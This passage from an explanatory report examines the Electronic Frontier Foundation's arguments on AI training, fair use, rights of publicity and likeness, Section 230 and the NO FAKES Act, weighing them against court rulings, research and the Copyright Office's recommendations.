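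EFF also doubted that a right to refuse training would help creative workers. In April 2023 it gave the example of Getty Images, which dominates stock and event photography and whose largest expense is fees to creative workers. If training required permission, Getty could add a clause to its standard contract that took the training right from every photographer who wanted its business, then build a model to replace them. Game companies were already having voice actors begin each session by recording a waiver of any control over training on their voices. In its later summary of the 2023 comments, EFF borrowed a comparison from the writer Cory Doctorow, one of its advisers, likening new rights for creators to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take.

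The Copyright Alliance answered that whether developers owe a fee is a separate question from how to divide it. That is legally correct, but EFF was predicting who would benefit. The waivers are good evidence for that prediction when applied to people who work on a large company's standard terms, but weaker evidence when applied to novelists, many of whom keep their copyrights and license them to a publisher.

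EFF's alternative doesn't protect the photographer's income either. If training is fair use, Getty can train on her pictures without a waiver. But so can everyone else, including the photographer herself and, in EFF's example, a child making a comic book. This is an argument for wide access to the tools. To protect wages, EFF looked to collective bargaining, as with the Writers Guild.

### Waiting for the courts

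EFF asked Congress to let judges apply the existing law first, because judges would have real facts in front of them while legislators would be guessing about a fast-changing technology. A mistake would also be hard to undo, since a new restriction could last for an author's life plus 70 years. EFF also criticized "draconian" statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss.

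EFF's opponents mostly agreed with it about the timing of legislation. The Copyright Alliance said current law was adequate for deciding fair use case by case, and the publishers wanted corrective legislation only if courts interpreted fair use too broadly. Participants at an industry discussion in March 2026, described by Bowen (2026) in *Axios AI+DC Summit*, said that with Congress moving slowly, the hardest copyright questions were going to judges.

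The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against EFF's side on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on memos that used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* page lists EFF among those who filed a brief in the appeal in September 2025. In its statement of the issue, ROSS stressed that its search engine produced only non-infringing output. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, nevertheless called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used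 the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. The ruling hurts EFF's argument that copying is usually fair when it leads to something that does not infringe. But ROSS took material from one company to build a rival to that company's product, which is less true of a general-purpose model. The ruling also does not bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing most of the large cases.

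### The premise that AI output would stay mediocre

In 2023 EFF told the Copyright Office that current generative AI systems were limited "by their very nature" to fairly low-quality output. It argued that a system that emulates common patterns will rehash a genre's themes and break new ground only by accident or when a creative person uses it. EFF gave machine translation as an example of useful but low-quality text, and expected AI to displace some demand at "the low end" of some creative labour markets.

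There was already evidence against the last part. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, freelancers on the website Upwork in the most exposed occupations, such as writing, lost about 2% of their monthly jobs and 5% of their monthly earnings. A record of high-quality work did not protect them.

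The claim about quality has not lasted either. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were AI-generated, strongly preferred the human writing when the models were only prompted. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing.

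EFF now writes about AI very differently. Its 2026 briefs compare people who make art with AI to Dorothea Lange and Marcel Duchamp, and its April brief calls the likely effects of AI "far-reaching, disruptive, and potentially harmful for some".

Several of EFF's arguments still apply now that AI output is better. Fair use requires no permission however good the output is, and tracing the owners of billions of web pages is no easier than it was in 2023. The bargaining-power argument gets stronger, because a better model gives a company like Getty more reason to replace its photographers. EFF's definition of market harm does not depend on quality either, but a court that accepts it must now be willing to leave large losses uncompensated, whereas in 2023 EFF could suggest that the losses would be small.

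The premise that AI output is mediocre mattered most to EFF's account of what a model learns. EFF had said that models pick up what many works have in common, and used this to explain both the mediocre output and the lack of infringement. If a model fine-tuned on one author's books can write passages that experts prefer to a trained writer's imitation, it has learned more than the common features of a genre. Some of what it learned may still be style, which EFF thinks nobody should own. But EFF can no longer cite dull output as evidence that the model took little of value.

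## Why EFF opposed new rights over likeness and style

The right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law, lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. In question 31, the Copyright Office asked whether Congress should create a federal version that would apply to AI-generated material. EFF would accept one only if Congress sharply limited it and used it to override broader state laws. EFF believed many states had already turned the right into a way to control what other people say about famous people.

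### From false endorsement to property

The right of publicity began as part of privacy law. From the late nineteenth century, American courts gradually let people sue over intrusions into their private lives, including the use of their name or face for someone else's benefit. This suited celebrities badly because many of them welcomed publicity and only wanted to be paid for it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), a federal appeals court coined the phrase "right of publicity" in 1953, when it held that a man could grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing his picture. Because he could sell this privilege, it resembled a property right more than a privacy right.

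EFF accepts that people should be able to stop false commercial endorsements. It cited two cases to show how far courts had gone beyond that.

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette company used a photograph of Lothar Motschenbacher's racing car in a television commercial. The company had changed the car's number and added a spoiler with the brand name, and viewers could not make out the driver's face. The Ninth Circuit let him sue because the car's distinctive markings could still identify him. The case is a poor example of overreach, because some viewers had recognised the car and assumed that the company sponsored him, which is close to the false endorsement EFF wants the law to prevent.

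*Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) is a better example. Johnny Carson hosted *The Tonight Show*, whose announcer introduced him with the words "Here's Johnny!" The Sixth Circuit thought customers were unlikely to believe that Carson was behind the toilets, and it rejected his privacy claim. He still won because the company had exploited his identity by using the phrase. If a plaintiff can win without showing that customers were deceived or his privacy was invaded, he comes close to owning jokes about himself.

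Later courts and legislatures extended the right of publicity further. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a long gown turning letters on a game-show set. Indiana law protects gestures and mannerisms. EFF complained that courts had no effective test for protecting free speech from such claims. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes the law professor Jennifer Rothman, whose book EFF also cited, as counting at least five tests with "bizarre and conflicting outcomes". EFF concluded that a broad federal right of publicity would work directly against copyright's purpose of encouraging new work.

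### Section 230 and Content ID

EFF also asked Congress to declare that the right of publicity belongs to privacy law and is not "intellectual property" under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That section generally protects a website from liability as the publisher of what its users post. If a user uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user, but a court will usually dismiss a claim against the site at an early stage. This protection does not cover intellectual property claims.

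Suppose a comedian uploads a fake video of a senator singing about his donors, and the senator threatens to sue the site. If his claim counts as a privacy claim, the site can rely on Section 230 and leave the video up, but if it counts as an intellectual property claim, the site has to defend the video on its merits, perhaps by paying lawyers to argue that it is parody. The site might well win, but the video earns it very little and deleting it costs almost nothing. EFF therefore expects platforms to give in to such demands even when the speech is lawful.

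Courts disagree about how Section 230's intellectual property exception applies to state publicity claims. The Ninth Circuit reads it as covering only federal intellectual property law, while the Third Circuit, in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), allowed a newscaster's state claim to proceed. Under either reading, Section 230 immunity would not cover claims under a new federal right that Congress classed as intellectual property.

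EFF compared likeness filters to Content ID, YouTube's system for checking uploads against recordings that copyright owners supply. It said that Content ID regularly flags lawful material, that some creators avoid music for fear of triggering it, and that music criticism is scarce on platforms with such tools. EFF feared that likeness filters would similarly discourage discussion of any public figure, even one long dead. A likeness filter could make more mistakes than Content ID, because recognising a face does not establish whether the video is satire or whether the person consented.

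EFF did not address how protecting platforms from liability can harm victims of malicious fakes. The uploader may be anonymous, abroad or without money, leaving the platform as the only party that can do much about the fake.

### A picture in someone else's manner

Question 32 was about AI output that imitates an artist's style. EFF wanted the outer limit of infringement to remain substantial similarity, copyright's existing test. It pointed out that many mostly original works, such as sequels and some new stories about existing characters, already infringe under this test.

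Suppose a painter is known for empty harbours at dusk, in flat teal and orange with heavy black outlines. A user asks an image generator for a bus station in her style, and the picture has her colours, outlines and mood. But she never painted a bus station, and the composition matches none of her work. If she sued for infringement, a court would disregard the palette, technique and mood, which nobody owns, and find little left to compare. She would probably win if the user had asked for her best-known harbour with one boat moved.

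A right in style would also let her stop the bus station. Unless Congress confined the right to AI, she could also stop an art student who painted it by hand. If she had learned her outlines from an older printmaker, he might be able to stop her. EFF also warned that the companies that own artists' rights would be the ones to use such a monopoly.

Congress could exempt the student by restricting only AI output, which is what the Office had asked about. EFF did not consider this narrower rule separately. The rule would address part of the painter's complaint, since a student takes years to learn her style while a generator can fill a client's order in seconds. But a judge would still have to decide where her style ends and the printmaker's begins, and people who use AI to make original pictures would bear the risk of a wrong guess.

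### Labels on AI material

EFF thought labelling AI material could have benefits, but that most of them, such as countering misinformation, had little to do with copyright. It wanted any requirement to be narrowly tailored to the harm it addressed and easy enough for nonprofits and small companies to meet. It also opposed labels that would create a new way to track people, which would threaten anonymous speech and reading. For example, a label showing only that a cartoon of the mayor was made with AI would not identify the user, but one that included the user's account number might let the mayor find out who they were.

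### The case for new protection

Labels do not help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic fake, because she suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. The U.S. Copyright Office cites 2023 research that found that 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit and that 99% of the people in them were women. Schools were dealing with pupils who made such images of their classmates. In one fraud, thieves used digital replicas of a multinational firm's staff to steal $25.6 million.

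Performers feared for their work. In April 2023 a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd drew more than 15 million views on social media. AI replicas had already replaced some voice actors, and film-makers had used digital extras in place of background actors. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA told the Office that many of its members cared more about AI than about higher wages. Record labels also have a commercial interest, since a convincing imitation can compete with the artists they have under contract. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quotes Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America as saying that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, though that figure does not measure support for a particular law.

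Whether a victim could sue depended heavily on the state. When the Office reported in July 2024, Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no right of publicity. Other states required proof that the person's identity had commercial value, or covered only commercial uses. Three states had recently passed laws dealing with replicas. Tennessee extended its right to simulated voices and to uses outside advertising, Louisiana protected living professional performers, and New York's law covered performers who had died. Copyright did not protect victims where state law fell short, because nobody can copyright a face or a voice.

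The false-endorsement right that EFF favoured would cover few of these harms. A classmate who circulates a nude fake is not selling anything, and the imitation Drake song was not an advertisement. EFF later gave a fuller answer in *NO FAKES is Neither Targeted Nor Proportionate*, which acknowledged that deceptive replicas do real harm but argued that existing law deals with much of it and that Congress could fill any gaps with targeted, proportionate measures.

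This has some support. Rothman told the Office that, jurisdictional hurdles aside, Drake and The Weeknd had straightforward claims under state law. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The remaining gap is widest for people such as little-known voice actors, whose voices may not be famous enough for state law to protect.

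### What the Copyright Office recommended

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that Congress urgently needed a new law on digital replicas, meaning recordings or images that realistically but falsely depict a person. It wanted the law to protect everyone, famous or not, and to cover noncommercial uses. The law would not ban making a replica, only distributing one while knowing that it was a replica and that the person had not authorised it. The Office decided against requiring intent to deceive, because people can use even an obvious fake to harass or ridicule its subject.

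The Office was close to EFF on several points. It thought the new right should not cover catchphrases and caricatures, as some state rights do. It saw no need for protection after death, but suggested an initial term of less than 20 years if Congress wanted to provide it. It also opposed letting people sign the right away permanently. The Office took artists' concerns about style seriously but recommended no new right for the time being. HHR Art Law notes that the Office pointed artists to existing law, including the Copyright Act and the federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act. The painter could use the Lanham Act if a gallery falsely sold the bus station as her work.

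The Office disagreed with EFF about state law and platforms. It wanted federal law to set minimum protections and let states go further. That would preserve the state laws EFF most disliked, and people who post videos online would still have to worry about the strictest of them, because their videos can be seen in every state. The Office also wanted to shield platforms from liability if they removed replicas after receiving notice, which means platforms could otherwise be liable.

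### The NO FAKES Act

The main bill on the subject is the NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) Act. The current text, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone a property right over highly realistic, computer-generated replicas of their voice or appearance. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after death and could renew it for up to 70 years in total if they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly. A committee amendment would count the continued sale of an old film or record as public use, so renewal could be easy for a star's estate.

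The bill meets part of EFF's 2023 test. It covers highly realistic replicas of a person's voice or likeness, so it would not cover the robot in a gown that evoked Vanna White, or Carson's catchphrase. It has exceptions for news, biography, criticism, satire and parody, though not for sexually explicit material. But it classes the right as intellectual property for Section 230, the opposite of what EFF asked for. It would override some state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not those that already existed on 2 January 2025. Claims like Carson's, which involve no replica, would also survive.

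EFF's recent criticism is not always accurate. In *Tell Congress*, an appeal to EFF's supporters, Trendacosta (2026) wrote that the bill would create a right in a person's "general style" and essentially require filters for anything that might be a replica. The bill's definition does not include style. After a valid notice, platforms that host user uploads would have to remove later copies matching the reported file's digital fingerprint, but they would have no general duty to search for replicas. Some might filter more widely to be safe, as EFF fears.

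Its objections to the takedown procedure are stronger. A person could report a video with an electronic signature, but the user who posted it would need to sign in person before a notary to contest the removal, and the platform could still decline to restore the video. A court clerk would have to issue a subpoena for the user's identity based on a notice and a sworn declaration, without a judge reviewing it first. The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, which includes a notice sent without considering the exceptions in good faith. Trendacosta thinks this would not deter a malicious sender. It would probably deter many ordinary senders, but a user would have to go to court to collect the penalty.

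In June 2026 EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Knowledge and other groups in a letter opposing the bill. EFF said a platform that misjudged whether a video was satire could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. That maximum applies to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to comply. Others would owe $25,000 per work, or actual damages and profits if those are higher. EFF is right, however, that the bill does not protect a platform that makes a reasonable mistake about satire. Its protection covers only a reasonable belief that something is not a replica.

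EFF also repeated its argument about bargaining power, warning that studios would make actors sign over their likenesses. The bill would forbid outright transfers during a person's life, limit most licences to ten years and require a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These limits would help, but they would not stop a studio from making a licence a condition of the job, and they would not apply where a union agreement covers replicas. Record labels would gain their own right to sue over imitations of artists signed exclusively to them.

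The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a companion bill in the House. Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, describes a flurry of copyright activity in Congress before the midterm recess, including bills in both chambers. The act had still not become law on 21 November, when the head of the talent agency CAA called on Congress to pass it (Galindo 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).
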